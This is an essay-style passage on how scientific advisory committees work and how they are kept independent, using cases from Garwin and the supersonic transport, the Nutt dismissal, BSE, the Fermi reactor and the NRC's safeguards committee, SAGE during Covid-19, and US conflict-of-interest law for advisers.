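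*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1970s book *Advice and Dissent*, describes how several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify in 1970, after Nixon's full-time science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had mentioned the report in public. Garwin had not volunteered. He told them that whenever Boeing failed to meet its contract, the Federal Aviation Administration had issued new specifications for a less desirable aircraft. He also said that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The comparison came from official noise figures, which were 125 decibels for the new airliner and a limit of 108 for ordinary jets. A difference of 17 decibels means about 50 times as much sound energy.

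Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the project. The Senate, which had approved the money by a wide margin in 1969, rejected it by 52 votes to 41 in December 1970. Congress ended the project four months later.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Garwin's doing. Environmental groups had made the airliner an issue in the 1970 elections, and the federal budget was tight. William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran a campaign against sonic booms from his home in the evenings, may have had more influence, and he used only public information. Garwin's time as an adviser had given him detailed knowledge of the project and made people listen to him, but opponents could make the case without a government appointment.

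Full-time officials mostly behaved differently. DuBridge had opposed the airliner in writing in March 1969. A year later he said he now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve its problems. He told one congressman, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the president's decision. In an April 1970 letter, reprinted in *Advice and Dissent*, he objected to the impression that Garwin's report was "highly critical" of the programme. The panel had recommended cancelling the programme, so the letter was misleading at best. His successor, Edward David, continued to withhold the report.

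Other full-time officials were less obedient. Several had sat on a separate government review of the airliner, and when Senator William Proxmire asked them in 1970 whether they had changed their minds, all except DuBridge replied that they mostly had not. Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 that airport noise would be a serious problem and that a fleet of these aircraft might damage the upper atmosphere. An aide to Proxmire said that Train had made people take the atmospheric danger seriously, when they had dismissed it as a scare story.

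### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the British drugs council while working as a university professor. British law sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. In 2008 the council advised the government to leave cannabis in class C, but ministers moved it to class B. In early 2009 Nutt published an article comparing the risks of taking ecstasy with those of riding a horse, and the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, made him apologise.

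Nutt returned to the subject in a lecture at King's College London in July. An edited version, published in October, led to a public argument over drugs policy. He said that cannabis carried a "relatively small risk" of psychosis, and that people who wanted ecstasy in a lower class had "won the intellectual argument". The new home secretary, Alan Johnson, demanded his resignation at the end of the month. According to *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009), Johnson wrote that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

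Johnson gave his reasons in the House of Commons, as reported in The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. He said the chair's role was to advise the government, not to criticise its policy. He added that Parliament had the final say and that ministers had to weigh factors besides science. He denied ignoring the council. The Home Office had accepted 20 of its 21 recommendations on cannabis and 11 of 13 on ecstasy. The opposition's spokesman and the think tank Civitas both agreed with the dismissal. In *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009), Civitas argued that the dismissal did not suppress Nutt's freedom of expression, and pointed to what he had agreed to on becoming chair.

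A minister does need to be able to talk frankly with a committee's chair, which is difficult when the chair is publicly attacking the minister's last decision. The count of recommendations is a less persuasive argument because it gives all 21 equal weight, and the one on cannabis that ministers rejected concerned the drug's classification, which was the subject of the quarrel.

Johnson also complained that Nutt had started a national debate without warning the Home Office. He later conceded that the department and the council's secretariat had known about the article and the lecture in advance, according to Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris’ claim that he misled MPs over Nutt*. Johnson's dismissal letter, quoted in Ginn (2009), *Stephen Ginn on David Nutt being sacked*, said that Nutt had gone beyond evidence and was "lobbying for a change in government policy". But under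 the 1971 act, the council must advise on what the government ought to do, including changing the law. Its job had therefore never been limited to evidence, although the act covers its advice to ministers and does not mention speeches by its chair.

Nutt said that any member could be "sacked at the whim of the Home Secretary", and asked what kind of independence that was. The statute protected the council but did not protect him from dismissal. After losing the chair, he kept his professorship and continued to criticise the government from that post.

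The other members could resign in protest, whereas a single adviser has no colleagues on a committee to do so. Two resigned at once, and others threatened to follow. Johnson met the council on 10 November and agreed to let it publish its advice when he received it, and to see the chair before rejecting any of it. Three more members resigned after the meeting, The Independent reported. The departures delayed the council's work. One working group suspended its outside work until it had a new chair, and another passed its task to the technical committee. The council got a new chair in January 2010 and in March recommended a ban on mephedrone, then a popular legal drug.

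### The rules that followed

Leading scientists, working with CaSE and the charity Sense About Science, drafted principles for the treatment of independent advisers. In December the Commons science committee asked the government to write such principles into the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers (UK Parliament, *Report on independent scientific advice to government*, 2009). The government published its own version in March 2010. By May the Ministerial Code included a fairly weak instruction that ministers "have regard to" this version.

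The *Principles of scientific advice to government* allow outside advisers to publish their research, speak to the media and explain their advice in public, even when it conflicts with government policy. Advisers should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. These rules would have allowed much of what Nutt said. But advisers and ministers must also avoid undermining "mutual trust", and the principles do not restrict a minister's power to dismiss advisers. A home secretary in Johnson's position could still say that the adviser had broken that trust. In *David Nutt comments on ‘Principles on scientific advice to Government’*, published by the Science Media Centre, Nutt said that trust works both ways and that ministers cannot impose it by decree.

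The drugs council's protocol of 2011 put duties on both ministers and the council's chair. Ministers must give written reasons for rejecting a key recommendation before the Home Office comments in public, and they aim to respond to all advice within three months. The chair does not need ministers' permission to speak publicly about drugs policy, but must first raise any substantive matter with them unless the council is already due to publish on it.

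### Could an employed adviser have done the same?

Employed advisers lack the protection of these principles, but British experience suggests that they do not always have to make DuBridge's choice. Sir John Beddington, the full-time government chief scientific adviser in 2009, said publicly that he agreed with Nutt that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco (Mitchell, *Britain: Labour government sacks chief drugs adviser*, 2009), and he disapproved of Nutt's dismissal (Times Higher Education, *Reefer madness*, 2009). His predecessor, Sir David King, had let it be known that the government left nuclear power out of its 2003 energy plans against his advice (Lawson, *Labour's thirst for power led to this confusion over drugs*). Both men stayed in office for years afterwards.

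Beddington was in a stronger position than his employment status suggests, because he did not work for Johnson and the department whose policy was in question could not dismiss him. Train had some similar protection, since his job was to warn about environmental damage. He also did not ask Congress to cancel the airliner, but said that governments should understand its effects before any country built a large fleet.

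A full-time adviser can sometimes contradict a minister about evidence and keep the job. Garwin went much further when he lobbied individual members of Congress to defeat a project that the president had approved. A full-time adviser would almost certainly have had to resign before doing that, giving up a salary and any influence over the next decision. Garwin risked only his place on a committee, though Nixon abolished the whole committee in 1973, so his colleagues may have lost their places partly because of what he did.

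## How the work is divided between officials and committee

Every part-time committee depends on full-time staff. David Nutt's council could give whatever advice it chose on cannabis, but it relied on Home Office officials to prepare its papers and pass its reports to the home secretary. Committee members judge the evidence and officials do most of the work before and after that, so how the work is divided between them matters a good deal.

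### One question, step by step

Officials usually put the question to the committee. An environment ministry, for example, might ask its standing committee whether a pesticide is harming wild bees. Under the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils*, the sponsoring department normally sets a committee's terms of reference, but the committee should help set its own agenda.

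The wording of a question can decide the answer. If officials ask whether anyone has proved that the pesticide kills bees in the field, the answer may be no, because hardly anyone has run the trials. If they ask how likely it is that normal use reduces the number of bees, the members can give an estimate and say how unsure they are. But a committee that chose all its own questions might study what interested its members and report after the minister had decided. *Cultivating Community*, a report on workshops held for committee secretariats in 2008 and 2009, suggests a compromise in which the chair, the secretariat and the department meet beforehand to agree on what the committee has to answer.

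The secretariat then gathers much of the evidence. It can find unpublished data in the department's files that the members may not know about. If the department withholds something, the secretariat should tell the chair and explain why. The members have to check that the research is reliable, ask for new research where there is too little, and say in their report where they have relied on information they did not review. Members give only a few days a year, so if they did all of this work themselves, they would have no time left for discussion. Officials working alone might miss an important study or leave out an awkward one, and the members would probably not notice.

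Officials usually write the first draft too. This saves the members' time, and officials tend to know how to write for a minister. President Johnson's staff had to attach short notes to Donald Hornig's long memoranda, and a committee of specialists writing its own report could easily make it too long as well. The risk is that the draft becomes milder each time an official revises it, until "probably harming bees" has turned into "no conclusive evidence of harm". When members discuss a text for publication over several meetings, the secretariat should keep each draft with the minutes, so that somebody can find out later when a sentence changed.

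The members are responsible for deliberation. The chair has to make sure that unorthodox views get a proper hearing, and any member may question a colleague's evidence, even outside his or her own field. Ministers and officials can attend as observers, but the minutes should record what ministers contributed, and the secretariat should keep the number of officials reasonable. If the people who would have to enforce a pesticide ban explain at length how hard enforcement would be, members may begin to judge the evidence by what the department can manage. Officials are still useful at meetings, because without them the members might spend a day on an option that the law does not allow.

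Under the code, members should aim for consensus but not force it. If they cannot agree, the report should give the majority and minority positions and the reasons for each, usually without naming members. The secretariat should not play down the disagreement in the summary, because the minister might then mistake a narrow majority view for settled science.

The code restricts dissenters more once the committee has reported. Members should support the committee's position and avoid undermining its authority. They may give interviews in a personal capacity but must not discuss the committee's work or reports in them. This is hard to reconcile with the government's principles, which leave advisers free to explain their advice in public. A member who thinks the majority is dangerously wrong therefore has to rely mainly on a dissenting paragraph in the report.

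The chair normally gives the committee's advice to the department in writing. In an emergency the chair can give it orally, but should confirm it in writing afterwards. The committee should usually publish its advice at the same time or soon after. The department should not make announcements on a subject the committee has advised on until the chair and members have cleared them. These rules make it harder for an official to give the minister a convenient version of a report.

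If the department seems to have misread the advice, the chair first talks to its policy officials, then raises the matter through the chief scientific advisers, as with a complaint about the government's principles. If that fails, the chair should be able to explain the evidence in public.

The last step is to check what the department did with the advice, and the code is weak on this. It suggests that committees survey or interview the officials they advise to learn whether and why they used the advice, whereas the department formally reviews the committee and can close it. The Food Standards Agency had a stronger arrangement at the time of the workshops. The chairs of its committees went to a meeting of the agency's board to confirm that officials had used their advice properly. This meant that someone who knew what the committee meant made the check, in front of the people responsible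 for the decision. *Cultivating Community* suggests that other chairs could ask to do the same.

### Steering by questions and papers

A secretariat can influence a committee without writing anything false. In the bee example, it could ask about honeybees, which live in large colonies that can replace lost workers, when the concern is wild bees, which mostly live alone or in small nests. It could bring the question to a meeting with a crowded agenda, or circulate the studies the manufacturer submitted and mention the others in a footnote. The minister could then draw the wrong conclusion from the committee's report even if every sentence in it were correct.

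The officials at the 2008 and 2009 workshops wrote a scenario about this danger. A department had already made a decision and framed a question so that the committee's report would support that decision. The members found out, publicly disowned the report, and caused so much bad publicity that committees across government had trouble recruiting experts. The workshop scenarios could be invented or could combine real events, so this one doesn't show how often such things happen, only that people who ran committees found it believable.

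They blamed part of the problem on what *Cultivating Community* calls a "dual personality". Some officials spent part of the week as a committee's impartial secretary and the rest in the policy team that used its advice. An official trying hard to be fair might still know, while drafting a question for the committee, which answer would cause trouble for the policy team. Under the present code, secretaries may be part-time but should be clear about which role they are in. This helps only if they can tell the two roles apart.

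The workshops also produced a list of warning signs, including a request that looks unlike earlier ones, a committee that has had no new members for a long time, and a chair or secretary who is too eager to please. A department's lack of comments on the draft report is another sign, because a department that needed an answer would normally have questions about it, though silence can look like respect for the committee's independence. The participants admitted that deliberate manipulation is hard to detect, especially when the secretariat does not know about the policy either.

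One remedy is to make the secretariat wholly independent of the department. A parliamentary question to Michael Meacher, an environment minister, raised this idea in December 2000, after the report of an official inquiry into BSE (Hansard, 2000). The secretariat would consist of administrators rather than scientists and would not draft the committee's advice. Meacher replied that the inquiry had not recommended replacing scientists with administrators, and had stressed that departments needed their own scientific expertise.

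### A department that cannot judge what it is told

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a form of it, variant CJD, from infected beef. The BSE Inquiry (2000) examined the government's actions up to that announcement. According to Meacher, nearly a quarter of the issues the inquiry raised concerned the management, operation and role of scientific advisory committees.

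The best-known example is the working party on BSE that the government set up in 1988 under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. None of its four members specialised in BSE or related diseases. They concluded that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. For years afterwards, ministers and officials quoted the first half of this conclusion as though it were established scientific fact. The BSE inquiry criticised ministers and officials for not reviewing the conclusion properly.

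Southwood's group had given an honest opinion and acknowledged that it rested on very little evidence. The department needed someone to ask why the group had judged the risk "remote", which findings would change its mind, and who was looking for them. A competent scientist on the permanent staff could have asked these questions without knowing more about cattle disease than Southwood did. The inquiry concluded that departments should keep enough in-house expertise to understand and evaluate both a committee's advice and the reasoning behind it.

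This standard is modest, but a department can easily fall below it if it treats a distinguished committee as a substitute for permanent scientists. The department will then struggle to write a good question for the next committee, and the members may end up making the decision because nobody in the department feels able to disagree with them.

Under the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils*, a committee should now state what new information would lead it to review its advice, and have a way to carry out that review. The secretariat should include people with relevant scientific knowledge or be able to call on them, and can borrow them from elsewhere if the department has none. Scientists in a secretariat can steer a committee more easily than administrators can, but they are also more likely to notice when a paper leaves out something important.

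### The Fermi reactor

American reactor regulation separates officials from the committee more sharply than the British system does. Full-time staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review a design, and a part-time body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then reviews it separately. The committee has existed since 1953, according to the NRC, and originally advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power while also protecting the public from its dangers.

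A chapter of *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the NRC, describes the committee's first major dispute. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The reactor, later named after Enrico Fermi, would be a fast breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. Only small experimental breeders had run before.

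In November 1955, part of the core of EBR-I, a small government breeder reactor in Idaho, melted during an experiment. Engineers want a reactor's chain reaction to slow down as its core gets hotter, because the reactor then partly controls itself. Earlier tests had shown that EBR-I's reaction sped up instead under some conditions, and scientists were investigating this in an experiment that they knew might melt the fuel. During the incident, which lasted about two seconds, the operator misunderstood the signal to stop and lowered the control rods by the slow method. The chief scientist hit the fast control, but this did not prevent the melting.

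The commission's staff studied the company's application while a subcommittee of the safeguards committee met separately with the engineers. In March one of the engineers described three accidents he was studying. In the first, the liquid sodium that cooled the core boiled away, and he calculated that the energy released would equal five tons of TNT. He had not yet worked out the figures for the other two. The company's consultants included Hans Bethe, who two years later chaired James Killian's panel on nuclear tests. Bethe thought that British assumptions about the energy of such a meltdown were unrealistic and that the reactor building might contain the accident.

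The full committee heard the company on 3 June and then discussed the case without it. Three days later the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the commission's general manager that there was not enough information to be sure that the reactor could operate at Lagoona Beach "without public hazard". The committee doubted that anyone could do the necessary experiments by 1959 or 1960, when the company hoped to start the reactor, unless the commission expanded its own research on fast reactors. Among other things, the committee wanted tests of a redesigned core in EBR-I, studies of whether melted fuel could fall together and restart the reaction, and more effort on EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that the commission had planned but not begun to build.

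The letter shocked the commission even more than the company. Officials had asked whether a private firm's reactor was safe, and the committee's reply included a complaint about their own research programme. The committee was better placed to make that complaint than the staff who ran the programme. Its members had not done the experiments or written the application, and could hardly have done either in a few meetings, but they could see that the two did not match.

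The officials also had trouble working out how worried the committee was. On 21 June Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, met the subcommittee to find out. Its chairman, the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, explained that the letter was a compromise that leaned towards the more cautious majority. All the members had accepted its conclusions, but they disagreed about whether the proposed experiments would provide the assurance they wanted. Brooks put his own confidence at about 95 per cent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 per cent.

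The letter left out a large disagreement. Letting the company start building while the experiments go on is reasonable if the chance of settling the safety questions is 95 per cent. At 50 per cent, the company may well spend a great deal of money on a reactor it can never run, and the commission will come under pressure to license it anyway. Under the present British code, the report itself would have been expected to explain the disagreement, but in 1956 the officials learned of it by asking.

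Brooks wrote two letters after the meeting. In the first, he said that the committee should take the most conservative view of the danger and leave the commission "to decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept". In the second, he argued that the best reason for building a prototype was to discover problems nobody had thought of, since many would be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affected safety.

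The commission gave the company a construction permit in August 1956, on condition that it prove the reactor safe before running it. The commission was entitled to grant the permit, but it did not publish the committee's letter. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, told members of Congress about the committee's doubts, and the governor of Michigan and several trade unions took up the issue. The unions' legal challenge reached the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961.

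### A committee with a basis in law

Congress reacted faster than the courts, amending the Atomic Energy Act in 1957 to make the committee a statutory body. Under the act, the committee must advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate, according to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The committee had to review each application for a power reactor licence, and its report became part of the public record, but the commission could still disagree with it.

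The committee used its new position within months. In November 1957 it reported on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, in *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957). The applicant, NACA, was a government body that Killian helped turn into NASA the following year, so outside experts were now checking a public agency's plans as well as a company's.

The committee also reviewed the Fermi reactor more than once. In 1956 its members recommended starting the reactor gradually, so that engineers could collect data before it ran at full power. They looked at the design again in June 1962. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) records that in October they reviewed an application to run the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat, and discussed it with the commission's staff and the company. That limit was a tiny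 fraction of what the reactor could produce.

In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium in the Fermi reactor, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the radioactive material stayed inside the building. The accident was close to what Brooks had predicted about trivial details, but far milder than the worst cases the committee had worried about. Cisler could reasonably have said that the design had passed a hard test, and McCullough could reasonably have said that such a test should not have been run near a town.

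### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The committee's work grew for decades as the NRC consulted it on more than the law required. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the statute allows, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025).

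The order's reasons concern the NRC as a whole: only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, it charges applicants by the hour, and in the president's view it has tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the drawbacks. The order also sets an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor. It does not attribute any of the delay to the safeguards committee, though a second review takes time, and the deadline leaves less time for one.

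In November 2026 the NRC published a rule to carry out the order, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. It requires the committee to have at least seven members. The statute sets only a maximum, fifteen, and the committee has recently had nine. The NRC will no longer have to refer licence renewal applications to the committee. The committee will also stop reviewing matters that the agency considers tangential to a plant's safety, such as emergency planning outside the site and defence against armed attack.

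Part of this is sensible, because members have few days to give and may do more good by studying an unfamiliar design than by reviewing a licence renewal for a familiar one. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule. The financial case is weak, though, as the NRC estimates savings of only about $390,000 a year, using a discount rate of 7 per cent.

Under the new rule, the committee will also lose its review of the NRC's safety research every three years, and its right to recommend a new regulation and get a reply within 90 days. Officials will therefore have more control over which questions it considers. The commission can still ask it for a particular study. But in 1956, some of the members' most useful advice was about whether the commission's research programme was adequate, a question the commission had not asked.

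The NRC's full-time staff is shrinking at the same time. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. The White House proposed cutting another 196 full-time posts in the 2027 budget. The agency also plans to rely more on safety data from the energy and defence departments. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would avoid repeating work without skipping any steps.

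The committee's members review what the staff have already analysed, so if that analysis becomes less thorough, nine outsiders cannot make up for it in a few days a month. A good staff can partly compensate for a weaker committee, and an alert committee can catch some of an overworked staff's mistakes, but the NRC is reducing both at once. It is too early to say whether this will make its decisions worse or only quicker.

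### Officials in the chair during Covid-19

SAGE, the group that advises the British government in a crisis, mixes officials and outsiders far more than the NRC does. Under the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils*, it is not formally a committee. It has participants instead of members, and several of the code's rules do not apply to it. Sir Patrick Vallance, then government chief scientific adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired SAGE throughout the Covid-19 pandemic, although both were officials and the code generally bars officials from being committee members.

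Academics did most of the scientific work, including John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who later became chief scientific adviser at the foreign ministry. Specialist groups prepared papers on subjects such as modelling and behaviour, SAGE discussed them, and the secretariat from the Government Office for Science wrote up an agreed position. Vallance and Whitty then took it to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and often answered questions about it beside him at televised press conferences.

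This arrangement let the academics benefit from a full-time adviser's access. When the chairs learned a decision was coming, they could ask SAGE about it the same week and take the answer directly to Johnson.

Vallance and Whitty helped to choose the questions, ran the discussion, approved the summary and explained it to ministers. Johnson therefore could not easily tell which parts of what he heard came from SAGE and which were Vallance's or Whitty's own judgement, and the academics could not tell whether their doubts had reached ministers. Even an official acting in good faith will leave out some qualifications when he has to persuade a prime minister, and one who sees the prime minister every day may begin to think about which advice he is likely to accept. If one adviser both runs the committee and briefs the prime minister, nobody else at the briefing is in a position to notice either.

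SAGE did not publish its minutes or the names of its participants in the first months of the pandemic, which made it harder for other scientists to find mistakes. It also led to suspicion when newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief political adviser, had attended some meetings. Downing Street said that he had gone to listen and had sometimes asked questions, but outsiders could not check this without a public record of the discussion.

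The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, has examined these arrangements in two reports. The first, published in 2024, covered preparations before the pandemic. The inquiry found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough. It also found that advisers had too little freedom to express differing views and that too few outsiders questioned their work, so groupthink often weakened the advice. It recommended red teams, which are groups of people from outside the usual circle who challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

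This finding suggests that adding outside experts is not enough to produce disagreement. The committees that prepared for a pandemic had many outside members, but officials had asked them mostly about influenza. Excellent influenza specialists can discuss influenza thoroughly without asking whether the next pandemic will be something else. A red team addresses this problem better than another specialist would, provided that somebody has to answer its objections.

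The second report, in 2025, covered the decisions taken during the pandemic. The inquiry thought that SAGE had given high-quality advice very quickly, but that the government had made the advice less useful by failing to say clearly what it was trying to achieve. This was a failure at the first step, framing the question. A modeller can estimate how much closing restaurants would reduce infections, but whether that reduction is enough depends on the government's goal. Only ministers can decide whether to aim to keep hospitals from overflowing or to drive infections as low as possible.

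Ministers sometimes did not ask for advice at all. In the summer of 2020 the Treasury paid part of the cost of restaurant meals under a scheme called Eat Out to Help Out. Vallance and Whitty were full-time advisers with very good access to the centre of government, but they told the inquiry that nobody had consulted them before the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced the scheme. Sunak replied that they had had chances to object between the announcement and the start of the scheme. Even if he was right, it is much harder for an adviser to stop a policy the chancellor has announced than to improve one he is still considering.

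When infections rose again that autumn, SAGE put a short national lockdown at the top of a list of measures for ministers to consider. Ministers received the advice but rejected it and chose milder restrictions. They were entitled to weigh the damage to jobs and schools, which was mostly outside SAGE's remit. The public found out about the advice only some weeks later, when SAGE published its papers.

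The inquiry also found that many academics had advised the government for long hours, without pay, while trying to keep up their university jobs, and that some had received abuse from the public. Advisory work that normally takes a few days a year had become close to a second full-time job. The inquiry recommended standard terms of appointment covering the likely hours, payment, and help with welfare and personal security.

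The government's code already partly addresses this for standing committees. It says they should have a plan for emergencies and discuss with their department what extra staff, pay and personal support their members would need. SAGE follows the code only as far as is practical, even though its participants are the people most likely to need that help.

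## When a member's employer is affected by the advice

The academics on SAGE could work unpaid through the pandemic because their universities kept paying them. An outside salary causes little trouble when the employer has little to gain or lose from the advice, but a committee on medicines may include a cardiologist who earns fees from the company whose drug it is judging. The United States has detailed laws for such cases, and researchers have studied enough votes by its medicines committees to provide some evidence on whether the money affects how members vote.

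### Conflict, bias and opinion

A conflict of interest is a fact about a person's circumstances that an outsider can check against a contract or a list of shareholdings. Bias is a leaning towards one answer that the evidence does not justify. The cardiologist may take the company's fees and still vote against its drug, while a colleague with no financial ties may favour the drug because she trained under its inventor. William Golden's remark about "honorable people" addressed only the worry about bias. Rules mostly deal with conflicts of interest because officials can check what a member is paid but cannot check the member's motives.

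A known opinion differs from a financial interest. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on American medicines committees, uses "intellectual bias" for the worry that a member is too firmly convinced already, and discusses it separately from money. David Nutt had strong published views on cannabis, but he stood to gain nothing from its legal classification. Scientists who have studied a drug for years will usually have an opinion of it, which is often why the government wants them. The opinion becomes a bias only if new evidence would no longer change it. A committee can deal with this by appointing people who disagree with each other. Excluding everyone with an opinion would leave it with people who had not thought about the subject.

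An official can also appear partial without having a financial interest. If she has to assess a company where her brother works, she gains nothing if the company does well, but other people may doubt that she will be fair. The test in American ethics rules (*Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, in the Code of Federal Regulations) is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. Her agency can still let her take part if it decides that its need for her outweighs that concern.

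### Ties of different strengths

Employment is usually the strongest tie a member can have to a company. An employee depends on the company for a salary and a career, owes it loyalty and confidentiality, and has a manager who may hear what was said at the meeting. Many employees also own shares in the company.

A shareholder has no manager to please and can normally sell the shares, but a large holding may be worth more than a year's salary. A contractor, such as a doctor who consults for a drug company, earns a fee and may want the next contract, though he often has other clients. A grant-holder receives money for research rather than for herself, but she may need it to keep her laboratory open. A former employee who has kept no shares has the weakest tie, mostly friendships, pride in past work and perhaps the hope of going back.

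This order holds only for ties of similar size. A researcher whose whole team depends on one company's grant has more to lose than a colleague who owns $500 of its shares. Sizes vary a great deal. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined what members of American medicines committees declared from 2001 to 2004. About a fifth of the consulting arrangements with a declared value were worth more than $10,000, and nearly a quarter of the contracts and grants were worth more than $100,000.

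### Government employee or representative

The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally applies when a federal agency sets up a committee with at least one member from outside the federal government. The committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). When Congress creates a committee by law, that law must also include provisions to keep the appointing authority and any special interest from improperly influencing the committee's advice, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013), the text published by the General Services Administration, which oversees these committees.

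The balance requirement applies to the committee as a whole, so it does not disqualify any particular member. It can also be hard to enforce. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to review whether certain trade committees were fairly balanced, because the statutes gave judges no standard to apply. A group that thinks an industry dominates a committee may therefore have to complain to Congress or the press.

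The agency then decides what kind of member each person will be. Someone appointed for their own judgement is normally a special government employee, who serves for no more than 130 days in any 365. Special government employees must file a financial disclosure statement and are subject to the conflict-of-interest laws. They are exempt from most of the limits on outside jobs and income that apply to regular officials, and hardly any working scientist could serve without that exemption.

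A representative member, who speaks for an industry, a union or some other group, is not a government employee. The agency expects the member to be partial and does not review the member's conflicts of interest. This is reasonable if everyone involved knows that the member speaks for, say, chemical manufacturers, but much less so if the agency uses the label to avoid paperwork and then treats the member's opinion as independent. Nazzaro, in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, testified for Congress's audit office that some agencies had wrongly appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives. Those members could have had large conflicts that no one in government checked for.

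### The criminal statute

Section 208 of the U.S. federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), covers special government employees as well as regular ones. They commit a crime if they take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child and an employer count as their own, as do those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. A scientist who works for a drug company and votes on its drug could therefore commit an offence even if the committee's decision would not affect her pay.

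Section 208 applies only to particular matters. An application to sell a drug is a particular matter because it involves a specific company. A safety standard for all drug makers is also one because it focuses on an identifiable class of companies, though officials call it a particular matter of general applicability. A debate about how much the country should spend on health is too broad to count.

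An agency can waive the ban for any individual employee if it decides that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, it can also grant a waiver if it decides that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, so a member with a substantial interest may still take part. The agency has some reason to be generous in making this second judgement, because the committee is its own and a meeting date is often approaching.

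Standing exemptions also apply without an individual decision. One lets officials ignore up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares. HHS, the federal health department, considers another, 2640.203(g), the most significant for advisory committee members.

### One company's vaccine and every company's vaccine

Under this exemption, a special government employee may advise on a matter of general applicability that affects his or her employer, provided the matter has no "special or distinct effect" on the member or the employer except as part of a class. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) gives the example of a chemist at a large drug company who sits on a committee developing standards for AIDS vaccine trials. The standards will affect his company, which is working on such a vaccine, but he may take part because they will have the same effect on every other organisation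 developing one.

The exemption would not cover him if the committee had to judge his own company's vaccine, or a rival's vaccine if the decision affected his company's sales. In another of the code's examples, a university employee may not help evaluate how their university has used a cancer research grant.

One reason for the difference is that a member can favour his own company more easily by approving its vaccine than by helping to write a standard that also binds its competitors. The government also needs company employees more when it writes a standard. People who have run vaccine trials know which requirements are practical, and many of them work for companies. Judging a single product requires the same kind of expertise, but the agency can more easily find someone with no tie to that manufacturer.

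The exemption does less to address interests that a whole industry shares. If a trial standard costs ten companies $10 million each, the chemist's employer loses as much as it would if the standard applied to it alone. It may be able to pass on more of the cost when its rivals have to pay too, which somewhat weakens its incentive to resist but doesn't remove it. The other members also wouldn't notice any favouritism, because a weak standard would help all ten companies equally.

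The exemption does not cover shares, even when it covers a salary. The code describes an engineer at a defence contractor who advises on the next generation of laser-guided missiles. His job would not prevent him from taking part, but he owns $20,000 of his employer's stock, so he needs a waiver or a separate exemption for shares. This reverses the ranking of ties given above, probably because a member can sell shares and keep serving, but can't give up his job without losing some of the current knowledge that made him useful.

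It is also unclear how small a class can be. In the code's jet propulsion example, which comes from a similar exemption for officials on leave from universities, an official may not help design a research programme if his university is one of only two or three likely to get the money, even when every university may apply. A testing standard for frontier AI models would directly affect only a handful of companies, so officials would have to decide whether the developers were a class, as vaccine makers are, or whether the standard affected each of them distinctly.

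### How often the regulator follows its committees

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best place to look for evidence, because its committees vote in public and their members declare their financial ties. Its full-time scientists review an application to sell a medicine, a committee of outside experts discusses it and votes, and the agency then decides whether to approve it.

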